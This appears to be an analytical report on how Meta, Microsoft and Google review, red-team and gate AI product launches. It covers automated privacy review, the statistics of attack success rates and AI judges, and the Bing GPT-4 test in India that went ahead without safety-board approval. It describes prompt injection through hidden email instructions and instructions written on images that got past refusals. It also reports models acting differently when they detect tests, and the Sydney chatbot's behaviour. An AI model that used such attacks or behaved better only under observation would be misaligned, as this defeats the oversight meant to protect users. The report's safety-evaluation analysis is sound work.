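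Meta's progress update supports part of this defence. Meta's strategy is to build hundreds of reusable requirements into the review system, such as deleting a user's data within a certain time of a request. When existing requirements may not cover a new product, as with some AI features, senior specialists decide what to do, and staff turn the decision into a new requirement. By this account, the software mostly applies decisions that experts have already made. The update also says privacy is a core part of how Meta evaluates its engineers' performance, which partly answers Krieger's point about incentives.

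In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, described a larger role for AI. In most cases AI does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and oversee the system. The AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems before the product reaches testing. People write the rules for how Meta uses and oversees the AI. The stated goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

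Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade before leaving, made a similar argument to NPR. She said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time, but that people must also check the systems.

### Where the accounts conflict

The 90 per cent figure is largely undisputed. According to Allyn and Bond, Protti wrote internally that automation and a larger role for product teams in 90 per cent of cases would "simplify decision-making". This shows what Meta planned in spring 2025, but not what share of cases it has automated since.

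The accounts differ more on who decides. The deputy privacy chief's statement and the "instant decision" could both be accurate if the software applies experts' rules to a team's answers, which is the second kind of automation in the table. Even then, a product could launch without a specialist reviewing it. According to the slide NPR saw, the old requirement for human approval would no longer apply by default, and Meta referred in its reply to projects that people do not assess.

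The slide is harder to reconcile with Protti's later account of experts checking AI's work. Protti doesn't say whether they check every case before launch, which would mean people still review everything, only faster, or just a sample, which would leave the other decisions to software. Meta may also have changed the process in the ten months between the two accounts.

The documents NPR described show that Meta considered automating reviews of AI safety and youth risk, but not that it went ahead. Meta's reply that it automates "only low-risk decisions" doesn't rule this out, because a feature for teenagers can raise minor questions as well as serious ones. The dispute therefore depends on whether Meta's system can tell minor questions from serious ones, and neither the documents nor Meta's reply includes an error rate.

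### Job cuts and court cases

Meta laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti's memo to employees did not give a total but presented the change as "freeing our teams to focus on the most complex and high-impact challenges", according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

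Regulators pursued several cases against Meta in 2026, but the main ones were not about automated review. The FTC is trying to tighten the 2020 order, and Meta argues that only the federal court can change it. A judge dismissed Meta's challenge, but an appeals court revived it. In April the US government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Meta was still making its argument at a hearing in November, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports.

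In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case brought by nearly every US state and territory over harm to young users. The terms include a two-hour daily limit for under-18s and a ban on showing them "likes", according to Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (2026). Software can check fixed requirements like these well. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion over false public statements about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Privacy and safety failures can be this expensive, but the amounts are not evidence for or against automated review.

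### How well AI models assess risk

Meta makes its strongest claim for AI judgement in content moderation, where it decides whether posts break its rules. In its May 2025 quarterly integrity report, quoted by Allyn and Bond, Meta said that language models were beginning to exceed human performance "for select policy areas". It divides moderation between people and AI much as it does product review. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people set the policies, check the models' performance, and make high-risk decisions such as final appeals over disabled accounts.

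The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, thinks this approach could bring large benefits, including fewer wrongly removed posts and better moderation in languages that have had little of it. But in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board also calls for more data, published findings and independent oversight.

AI's success in content moderation is only modest evidence that it can review products well. A moderator compares an existing post with a written policy, and appeals reveal some of the mistakes. A product reviewer has to predict what people will do with a product they have never used, and may not learn for months whether the prediction was right.

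Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is unsuited to safety review. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, they say that risk assessment means finding new and unintended dangers, whereas a model can only repeat patterns from its training. They add that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of product.

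The claim about new dangers is too strong. A model can apply what it learned about one product to another, which is also how human reviewers recognise many risks. The argument about past approvals is better, but it also applies to fixed rules, because staff base those on earlier decisions. Human review has the same problem. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji themselves note that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

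A fair test can't treat past human decisions as correct. If it measures agreement with those decisions, a model that misses the same danger as a human reviewer gets credit for it. A better test would give models and experts the original documents for some products that later caused problems and some that didn't, then compare the dangers each missed and the false alarms each raised. The products would need to be recent enough that their problems were not in the model's training data.

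### Whether automation frees experts for hard cases

The case for automation is that specialists waste much of their time on routine work, so software should handle the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to people. This is a reasonable aim, and software can save time on hard cases too if it fills in the forms that used to take experts hours.

The plan requires software to recognise easy cases, but triage sometimes mistakes hard cases for easy ones and easy ones for hard. Cases that combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way are especially risky because rules can miss them. For example, Meta's AI app had a public feed that showed users' questions to the chatbot. According to Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, many users did not realise that their questions were public, including ones about a rash or a legal case. Public feeds and chatbots were both familiar by then, and a questionnaire that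 asked about each separately could have produced sensible requirements for both while missing the danger that people would treat the chatbot as private. How Meta reviewed the feed is not public, so we don't know whether its automated system missed the problem.

The company must also use the saved time for review. Suppose reviewers handle 1,800 cases a month, close to Meta's average, and 90 per cent of them are simple. For this example, we can invent the hours and say that each simple case takes one hour and each of the other 180 takes ten.

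Simple cases = 1,620 × 1 = 1,620 hours

Hard cases = 180 × 10 = 1,800 hours

Automating the simple cases would remove 90 per cent of the reviewers' cases but only 47 per cent of their work. If the company kept all its reviewers, they could give each hard case 19 hours instead of ten. If it cut staff by 47 per cent, each hard case would still get ten hours. But someone also has to audit the automated decisions. Checking a tenth of them at three hours each would take 486 hours a month, which would leave the smaller staff about seven hours for each hard case.

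In an October 2025 memo, Meta promised more attention to hard cases and announced job cuts. It could do both if the cuts removed less reviewer time than automation saved. Meta could have shown whether this was so by publishing the number of reviewers and the average time for a complex review before and after the change. The reported loss of more than 100 people shows only that Meta did not keep all of the saved time for review.

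Finally, the company must find the errors in its automated decisions. Meta told NPR that it audits these decisions, but gave no sample size or results. Suppose that 90 per cent of its roughly 21,600 reviews a year end without a person looking at the product, and that auditors check 300 of these at random. If they find no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, or about 190 products a year. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, auditors would need to check roughly 3,000 cases and find none. The FTC's assessor could also check a sample, but assessments happen every two years, so many of the products would already have been in use for more than a year.

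## Testing many products with few specialists

Human and software reviewers can judge only the evidence that testing produces. Red teaming and systematic measurement produce different evidence, and a company with hundreds of products has to decide how much of each it has the resources to do.

### What each kind of test shows

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden instructions to display a malicious link. If a red teamer gets this attack to work once, the company knows that it is possible, but not whether it works on every second email or on one in 10,000. A failed attempt proves even less, because a better-worded email might have succeeded.

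To estimate the rate, testers could write 1,000 emails with hidden instructions, run them all through the assistant and count the malicious links. They could repeat the test after every update to see whether the assistant was getting safer. But the emails contain only the tricks the testers thought of. If they all hide the instructions in the message text, the assistant could pass every test and still obey instructions hidden in an attached picture, which a red teamer might think to try.

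The company can then turn the red teamer's discovery into a new batch of test emails to measure how common the failure is and check whether a repair worked. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool that lets agent developers save a red-team finding as a test that runs automatically when they change their software.

### Microsoft's first 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, when the team mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine learning models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of these products were models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and the others were copilots, plugins (add-ons to other software) and other applications or features with a model built in. In 2021 the team focused on application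 security. After Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, the team tested many more products that connected a model to tools and data, and it increasingly looked for harmful content as well as security flaws.

The team describes each threat in five parts. The table shows these parts for the email assistant and for a chatbot that the team tested by posing as distressed users.

| Part | What it records | Email assistant | Chatbot |
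|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises emails | A general chatbot |
| Actor | The person the tester imitates | A scammer | A user who has lost a loved one or talks of self-harm |
| Methods | The steps that produce the failure | Hiding instructions in an email | Holding a long conversation in that role |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model confuses instructions with data | Poor safety training |
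| Impact | The harm that could follow | Stolen data or harmful software | Damage to the user's mental health |

The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when someone works hard to extract it, yet most research on AI safety assumes a hostile user.

One operation tested a model that accepts a picture and a written request and replies in text. The testers played a hostile user with the same access as any customer. They first typed requests for help with illegal activities, and the model usually refused. After trying various other techniques, they wrote malicious instructions on a picture, and the model often complied because its safety training had not covered pictures well enough.

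This model could have scored well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) if all the questions were typed, so the operation's finding was valuable. But the published account gives frequencies only as "usually" and "often", so a reader can't tell whether the trick worked 60% or 90% of the time. Red teamers do sometimes count results, as in another operation that tested an image generator for gender stereotypes. They requested scenes with, for example, a secretary and a boss, without giving anyone's gender, then generated 50 images for each request and labelled the people by hand.

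Several of the team's lessons are about saving effort. The testers start with the harm a product could cause and work backwards to the attacks that might lead to it. They also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For example, a large model may follow instructions written in a code such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, but testers don't need to try this on a small model that can't decode them. Simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model's inner workings.

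The team also recommends attacking the whole product, as a penetration tester would in the Security Development Lifecycle. In a video-processing application, the testers found an outdated component that let an attacker use a specially made video file to reach Microsoft's internal resources. Testing only the AI model would have missed this flaw because it was in ordinary software. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

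The red team finds problems, and the product teams fix them. This division frees specialists for the next product and avoids the conflict, described earlier, of having the same people attack and defend a system. But the benefit of an operation then depends on what the product team does afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations in detail but do not report how many of the 80 operations found a serious problem, how long they took or how often a fix held. Their paper is good evidence of what specialists can find, but not of how much safety a company gains from one more operation.

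### Who tests what now

Microsoft says the team's testing increased 1.5 times in 2025. The specialists have also started testing for new kinds of attack, such as planting false information in an assistant's memory, and worked on detecting hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

Most products still depend on other testers. Microsoft divides the work roughly as follows:

- Product teams run baseline tests of the risks and safeguards in their own products, using simplified central guidance, and record the results in a shared system.
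- Central measurement teams run common tests on generative AI. Their internal platform includes public benchmarks for hazardous content, fair representation of people, AI companionship and the abilities of agents, among other subjects.
- The AI Red Team takes new, high-impact technologies and risks.

The arrangement uses each group for what it does best. A product team knows its users, a central platform can run the same tests on hundreds of products, and the red team can spend weeks on something unfamiliar. The arrangement works less well for a product that looks ordinary but has an unusual flaw. The product team may not know how to look for the flaw, the common tests may not include it, and the red team may never see the product.

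Microsoft has tried to reduce the work of writing and running new tests. ASSERT, a free tool it released in June 2026, starts from a written requirement, such as a rule that an agent must ask before sending an email. It breaks the requirement down into specific kinds of behaviour, generates test cases, runs them on the product and scores the results. A team can run the same tests before launch and again on the live product, which should show whether an update has made the agent less likely to follow the requirement.

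Microsoft also uses outside experts. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that do general AI risk work and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It plans to work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop shared datasets and procedures that make adversarial tests easier to repeat, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

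In July 2026 the red team announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can fully supply the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that testing now requires. This is sound, since a tester who doesn't speak a language will struggle to judge an insult in it. Some evidence suggests that safety training carries over between languages. When the red team tested models from Microsoft's Phi-3.5 family, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals learned in English transferred surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But those languages are widely used, and the result may not hold for languages with much less text to learn from.

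So far, the alliance has added modestly to Microsoft's testing capacity. A research group at New York University received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), as did the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026). If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they don't have to test any Microsoft product. Microsoft is still building the second part of the alliance, a network of specialists who could add more capacity by joining red-team operations directly.

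Google also separates routine work from unfamiliar work. Its Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed the 350 exercises mentioned earlier, runs unstructured, human-led tests of text, audio, images, video and agents, supplemented by automated attacks. A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system, such as advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google's assistant draw on a user's own data.

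Agents are hard to test on the real internet, because an agent that fails might buy something, post something or break the law. Google has therefore built a sandbox, a closed copy of the kinds of online services and attacks an agent would meet. Google is also introducing "Buddy Agents", which watch the agent under test, record what it does and check in real time whether it follows the rules. Buddy Agents let Google run long tests without a person watching each step. The results depend on how closely the sandbox resembles the internet and whether the Buddy Agent notices the same problems a person would.

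### Building a safeguard once

A company can also reduce testing by having many products share the same safeguards. With Microsoft's image models, this saves some work but does not eliminate it.

The developers of MAI-Image-1 first filtered material such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse out of the training data, so that the model would be less likely to learn how to depict it. They then tested the model with no other safeguards. It still produced some harmful pictures, especially when testers disguised their requests.

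Next, the developers switched on filters that screen both the request and the finished picture, and tried a collection of adversarial requests. A few pictures needed a closer look, though most of these were mild or ambiguous. The developers added more detectors and tested again with a public benchmark, where the improved filters blocked more pictures. A final check on child safety led to the stricter filter described earlier. Testing the model first without filters showed how much the product would depend on them.

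MAI-Image-2 inherited these filters, but its developers couldn't assume they would work as well. A filter that works on one model's pictures may miss something in its successor's more detailed ones. The developers' manual review found very few pictures that might be harmful. One showed a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. Such pictures appeared sporadically, with no pattern pointing to a particular fault, and Microsoft rated the model's risk as low. The pictures came from private benchmarking, so they are better evidence about the requests in that benchmark than about what the public would ask for.

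The table sets out what passes from one layer to the next and what a careful company would still test.

| Layer | What later products inherit | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Less exposure to violent and abusive pictures | Whether a newly trained model can still produce them |
| Model | Filters, and the tests that helped to improve them | Whether the filters recognise problems in the new model's pictures |
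| Platform (Foundry) | Extra filters, with stricter ones for imagery of children | Uses by customers whose products Microsoft has never seen |
| Application (Bing Image Creator) | The safeguards of the layers below | The application's own instructions to the model, and what its users ask for |

Small parts of a product can affect its output. MAI-Image-1 has a "prompt enhancer", which rewrites a user's request before the model receives it. If developers changed the enhancer, the same request could produce a different picture even if the model and filters stayed the same.

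Companies can share tests across products, as well as safeguards. After launching MAI-Image-1, the developers built a platform that generates and runs safety tests for their image models, because experts could not keep testing every possible harm by hand. The platform supported the launch of MAI-Image-2 and adds to Microsoft's central library of tests. Microsoft also uses problems found on Foundry to improve its applications, and problems found in its applications to improve Foundry. But a mistake in a shared filter, like one in a shared model, can affect many products at once.

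Ordinary software security has a stronger form of sharing. Some websites once let attackers run database commands by typing them into a search box. A shared developer framework can prevent this by always treating what a user types as data rather than as a command. Every product that builds its queries through the framework avoids this class of flaw, so reviewers can check the framework instead of each query.

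Nobody can yet set firm limits inside a language model, which receives instructions and data as one stream of text, but developers can set them around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted material could produce any output. In Google's Chrome browser, the agent can interact only with data related to its task, and it needs the user's confirmation before it pays for something, posts on social media or uses a password. Microsoft has similar permission and approval rules for Copilot Cowork.

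Both companies combine these limits with AI safeguards that can make mistakes. Chrome, for example, has a second model that vetoes actions the user did not intend and a classifier that looks for hidden instructions on web pages. These safeguards need more repeated testing than permission rules do, which matters for a company with few testers. Engineers can check a permission rule much as they check other software, and the rule will keep working when someone replaces the model. But they have to measure a classifier's error rate again whenever the model, the attacks or the users change.

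### Does automation widen coverage?

The AI Red Team says that automation lets it cover more risks. Its main tool, PyRIT, is a free collection of test requests, ways of disguising them, multi-step attacks and software that scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team used to do all its red teaming by hand, and that PyRIT now automates part of the work and helps the team find serious problems faster.

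"Coverage" could mean the number of attempts, the number of products tested or the range of harms. Automation certainly increases the number of attempts, since software can send thousands of requests overnight. It probably increases the number of products tested too. The team went from about 80 operations in nearly four years to more than 100 in 2025 alone, but it may also have hired more people, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from automation.

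The case is weakest for the range of harms, because people often supply the ideas and software generates variations on them. Google attacks its Chrome agent with examples written by security researchers and variations produced by language models. ASSERT starts from a written requirement, so it is unlikely to test for a danger that nobody wrote down. If the requirements for a health assistant covered only the accuracy of its answers, thousands of generated questions about calf pain might never include a user who forgets to mention a flight.

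This limit should weaken as models improve, because a capable model can suggest attacks that its users had not considered. But someone or something must still recognise when an unfamiliar reply is harmful. Automated testing usually leaves that decision to another AI model, known as a judge, and reports the results as a percentage, though both the judge and the percentage can mislead.

### What a success rate measures

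Automated red teaming often produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. A reviewer might compare these rates to decide which of two products is safer or whether a fix worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons are unsound. Both rates have to measure the same thing accurately.

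The researchers, all from Microsoft, examined a published study in which one attack succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and a rival attack on 31 per cent. The winning attack had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if the best reply was harmful, whereas the rival had a single try. If each try has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

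1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 392 times has a 98 per cent chance. The study's result could therefore be due more to the number of attempts than to a better method.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They made 160 supposedly harmful requests without any tricks and asked for 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes replies more varied. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that elaborate attacks may work only slightly better than repeating a plain request.

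The failure rate for a single try shows how often a product will fail by accident, because an ordinary user asks once. The rate over many tries is more realistic for a determined attacker, who can ask hundreds of times. This is another reason to specify the actor in every test. If a central platform lists both kinds of rate in one column, the company could send its specialists to the wrong product.

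The requests can also be poor tests of safety. Many of the 160 in the earlier study were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They thought that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. When a test counts answers to harmless requests as failures, a product that refuses everything looks safer than a helpful one.

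These examples come from academic studies, mostly of older models, so they don't show that Microsoft's own platform makes the same mistakes. But the arithmetic of repeated tries applies to any product whose replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, so the operation with the picture didn't need a valid percentage to show that the model had a weakness.

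### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. The success rate it reports is, on average,

(share of harmful replies it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless replies it flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two products that both fail on half of all attempts. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each, but it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. It therefore reports failure rates of 60 per cent for the first and 46 per cent for the second, although the two are equally safe.

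The problem is worse when failures are rare, as a company would hope they are shortly before a launch. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the judge reports

(0.90 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99) = 5.9 per cent

If the developers then halve the true rate, it reports

(0.90 × 0.005) + (0.05 × 0.995) = 5.4 per cent

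The product has become twice as safe, but the reported rate has barely changed. In a test of 1,000 replies, chance alone could easily produce a larger change.

A company can calculate the true rate from the reported rate if it knows the judge's error rates precisely. If the judge in this example really flagged 4 per cent of harmless replies instead of 5, a reported rate of 5.9 per cent would mean a true rate of about 2.2 per cent, more than double the first estimate. Error rates also differ between products. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a safe style of reply from one model, Claude 2.1, for a harmful one. People therefore have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product, which takes up some of the time that automation saved.

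Even this check can go wrong when people disagree about the right answer. Testers usually ask several people to rate each reply, treat the most common rating as correct and choose the AI judge that agrees with it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select a poor judge. The problem arises when a rater thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable but has to choose one, because people and AI models may make that choice in different ways.

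The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, compared five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The ratings didn't show how many people would have accepted either answer, so the researchers tried several assumptions. In one, 30 per cent of the ratings that did not call a comment toxic came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method then chose a judge that made the same decision as the human raters on 55 per cent of comments, when another of the five would have done so on 84 per cent. If the share was 20 per cent or lower, the usual method chose the best judge. The risk of choosing a worse judge therefore depends on how ambiguous the task is, which a company may not know until it asks its raters whether they would accept more than one answer.

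Some remedies are fairly inexpensive. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. Adding a "maybe" option worked about as well with a third as many ratings. A central team could add that option to its instructions once, and every product team would benefit.

Better rating forms don't help if the raters lack subject knowledge. The AI Red Team found that AI judges work well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues say only experts can accurately assess replies in these fields. AI models have improved since then, but a company would still need clinicians to confirm that a newer judge could recognise a dangerous answer about calf pain.

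A product can also distort the results by behaving differently when it is tested. Microsoft describes research in which models that reason before answering became more likely, when they detected a test, to comply with harmful requests framed as hypothetical or without consequences. An obviously artificial test could therefore make such a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, while a model that behaved better under observation would look safer than it is. More realistic tests, such as those in Google's sandbox, should reduce both errors, as long as the agent can't tell the sandbox from the internet.

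## The launch gate and who can stop a release

A worrying test result matters only if someone can hold the product back because of it. Companies have many pre-launch steps that they call reviews or approvals, but not all of them give anyone that power. A step is a launch gate if it meets three conditions. First, the launch cannot go ahead without it, either because the release software blocks the launch or because staff reliably follow a rule. Second, someone outside the product team can refuse to approve the launch. Third, the company records refusals and waivers as well as approvals.

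The table compares a gate with three weaker steps, using the assistant that remembers users' symptoms.

| Step | What happens | Can the team launch anyway? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A clinician recommends that the assistant ask about recent travel | Yes | At most, the recommendation |
| Checklist | The team ticks a box to say it has tested answers about chest pain | Yes, once it has ticked the box | The team's own statement |
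| Notification | The team tells a central office that the feature stores health data | Yes, once it has sent the notice | That the office knew |
| Gate | A reviewer outside the team must approve the feature before the software will release it | No, unless someone with authority grants a waiver | The decision, the reasons and who made it |

Advisers who know a product very well can still fail to stop its release. Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in 2023 despite warnings from OpenAI, which had supplied the technology, according to Business Standard (2023).

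Real processes often mix these steps. In Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing, sensitive uses require "notification to our Office of Responsible AI and additional governance steps". The notification is not a gate, but the additional steps are if the Office can refuse approval. For generative AI, Microsoft wrote in 2025 that experts give each team "recommendations and requirements" before deployment. A team can ignore the recommendations, and the requirements work as a gate only if the team cannot release the product until it meets them. Microsoft's dashboard tracks which teams have completed their requirements, but this does not necessarily block a launch. The Security Development Lifecycle's Final Security Review was more clearly a gate, because a product could not ship if the advisor refused, unless management overruled the refusal.

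A gate also needs waivers, because without them a team with an urgent security fix and one missing document would have to delay the fix or bypass the process. Recording each waiver makes the exception visible, and many waivers for the same requirement suggest that the requirement is unworkable or that teams are neglecting it. But the person who grants the waiver should not be the one who wants the launch. Microsoft requires a written explanation when risks remain in a purchased application, which creates a useful record but by itself lets the team approve its own exception.

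### Google's two levels

A Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Google has far more applications than models, so it handles applications through launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and several forums for particular kinds of application.

According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the requirements for an application depend on the product, its intended users, its planned capabilities and the kind of output it produces. An application that generates audio or video must include a robust way to identify its output as AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark. One that is open to minors may need parental supervision and age-appropriate content. Executives with expertise in responsible AI assess the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch the application. A video-making application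 for schoolchildren would therefore need one approval for the underlying model and another for the application itself, with the watermark and parental controls checked at the second.

Google's wording suggests that launches need these approvals, but it is less clear how independent the approvers are. The model forum is part of the organisation that builds the models, and Google doesn't say how many of its members come from outside the teams they judge. Independence matters most at the model level, because refusing a model delays every product waiting for it. The forum therefore has more influence than any application reviewer, and probably faces more pressure to approve.

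Google also publishes more about approvals than refusals. When it launched Gemini 3, it released a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. Outsiders can examine that reasoning but cannot tell whether the forum has ever rejected a model.

### An older gate for reliability

Google reviewed launches on a large scale long before it had AI chatbots. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, describes a team of launch coordination engineers who checked whether new services would keep working under heavy use. They advised product teams, took them through a checklist and signed off launches they considered safe. One engineer handled 350 launches in three and a half years. The team averaged five members, so the book estimates that it handled more than 1,500 launches in that time.

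This works out to about 100 launches a year per engineer. At that rate, Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews would take 25 full-time reviewers, which a company of its size could easily afford. It would probably need far more, though, because safety is harder to check than reliability. An engineer can estimate how many requests a new service will receive, send it that many and see whether it fails. A reviewer of a health assistant first has to work out which replies would count as failures.

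The checklist tended to grow, so the engineers had to limit additions. They wanted evidence that each new question mattered, ideally from an earlier launch that had gone wrong, and for a time a vice-president had to approve each addition. They also gave low-risk launches a much shorter list. Even so, by 2009 Google was notorious among its own staff for making small services hard to launch.

Reviewers of AI products could copy the short list for low-risk launches. The rule about past failures is riskier because, while it keeps out pointless questions, it would also exclude questions about harms that no product has caused yet, such as those from a new kind of agent.

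### Releasing in stages

A company can also release a product to a small group and decide later whether to release it more widely. Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork to customers in its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. According to Microsoft, the first stage limited exposure while the team looked for real-world problems and checked that the safeguards worked. Microsoft also gave selected customers a private preview of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, before a public preview in August.

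Staged release is only a partial gate because the first users already bear the risk. The move to the next stage is a gate only if someone outside the team must approve it. Microsoft says assessment teams reviewed the test results and safeguards for its image models at every release checkpoint. As with Copilot Health, Microsoft does not say what result would have kept Cowork from general release. The table suggests some sensible reasons for holding it back.

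| Stage | What it could reveal | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork, limited access | Whether users read an approval request before they accept it, and how the agent handles strangers' emails | Cowork sends or changes something without the user's permission |
| Cowork, general availability | Rare failures, and problems among less experienced users | A serious failure that Microsoft cannot quickly block |
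| Copilot Health, selected US adults | Whether people answer the follow-up questions, and whether they misread the advice | Clinicians confirm that a reply could lead someone to delay urgent care |
| Copilot Health, any later expansion | How teenagers or people in other countries use it | The team has tested it only with US adults |

A small first stage will miss rare failures. Suppose 5,000 people each give an agent 20 tasks, or 100,000 tasks in all. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would turn up about ten times. One that happens once in a million tasks would have a 90 per cent chance of not appearing, but would happen about ten times a day if the agent later handled ten million tasks a day.

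In 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, argued for testing with the public, saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes him in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* as an example of an approach it considers dangerous. Mehdi is right that a laboratory cannot reproduce everything users do, but this supports a small, closely watched release better than a large one, and the company needs someone to read users' complaints.

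Microsoft appears to have missed warning signs in early tests of its Bing chatbot. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Users in India appear to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). A Microsoft employee wrote on Twitter that a year of running the chatbot in several markets had brought no complaints of this kind. According to Semafor, he then conceded that a few seemed to have escaped the team's notice.

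### Launches that went around the gate

Tests in India also led to a long dispute about approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. According to the article as published by NZ Herald, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

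Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later evidence supports his central claim. After The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had used the model before the board evaluated it. Microsoft's confirmation contradicts Shaw's denial about the tests, but not his separate statement that the 2023 release had approval.

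On these accounts, the board did not meet the most basic requirement of a gate, since Microsoft could launch without its approval. Campbell did not think the model posed a great risk, but in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she argues that the company needed to set a strong precedent before the technology became more powerful. Her argument is persuasive because a team that learns to skip the gate for a fairly safe model may also skip it for a dangerous one.

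The joint safety board's records proved more useful than its power to refuse. In winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI. Gizmodo, summarising the New Yorker's account, reports that the misstatement came to light when a director asked for the documents. Without written records of approvals, the director could not have made that check.

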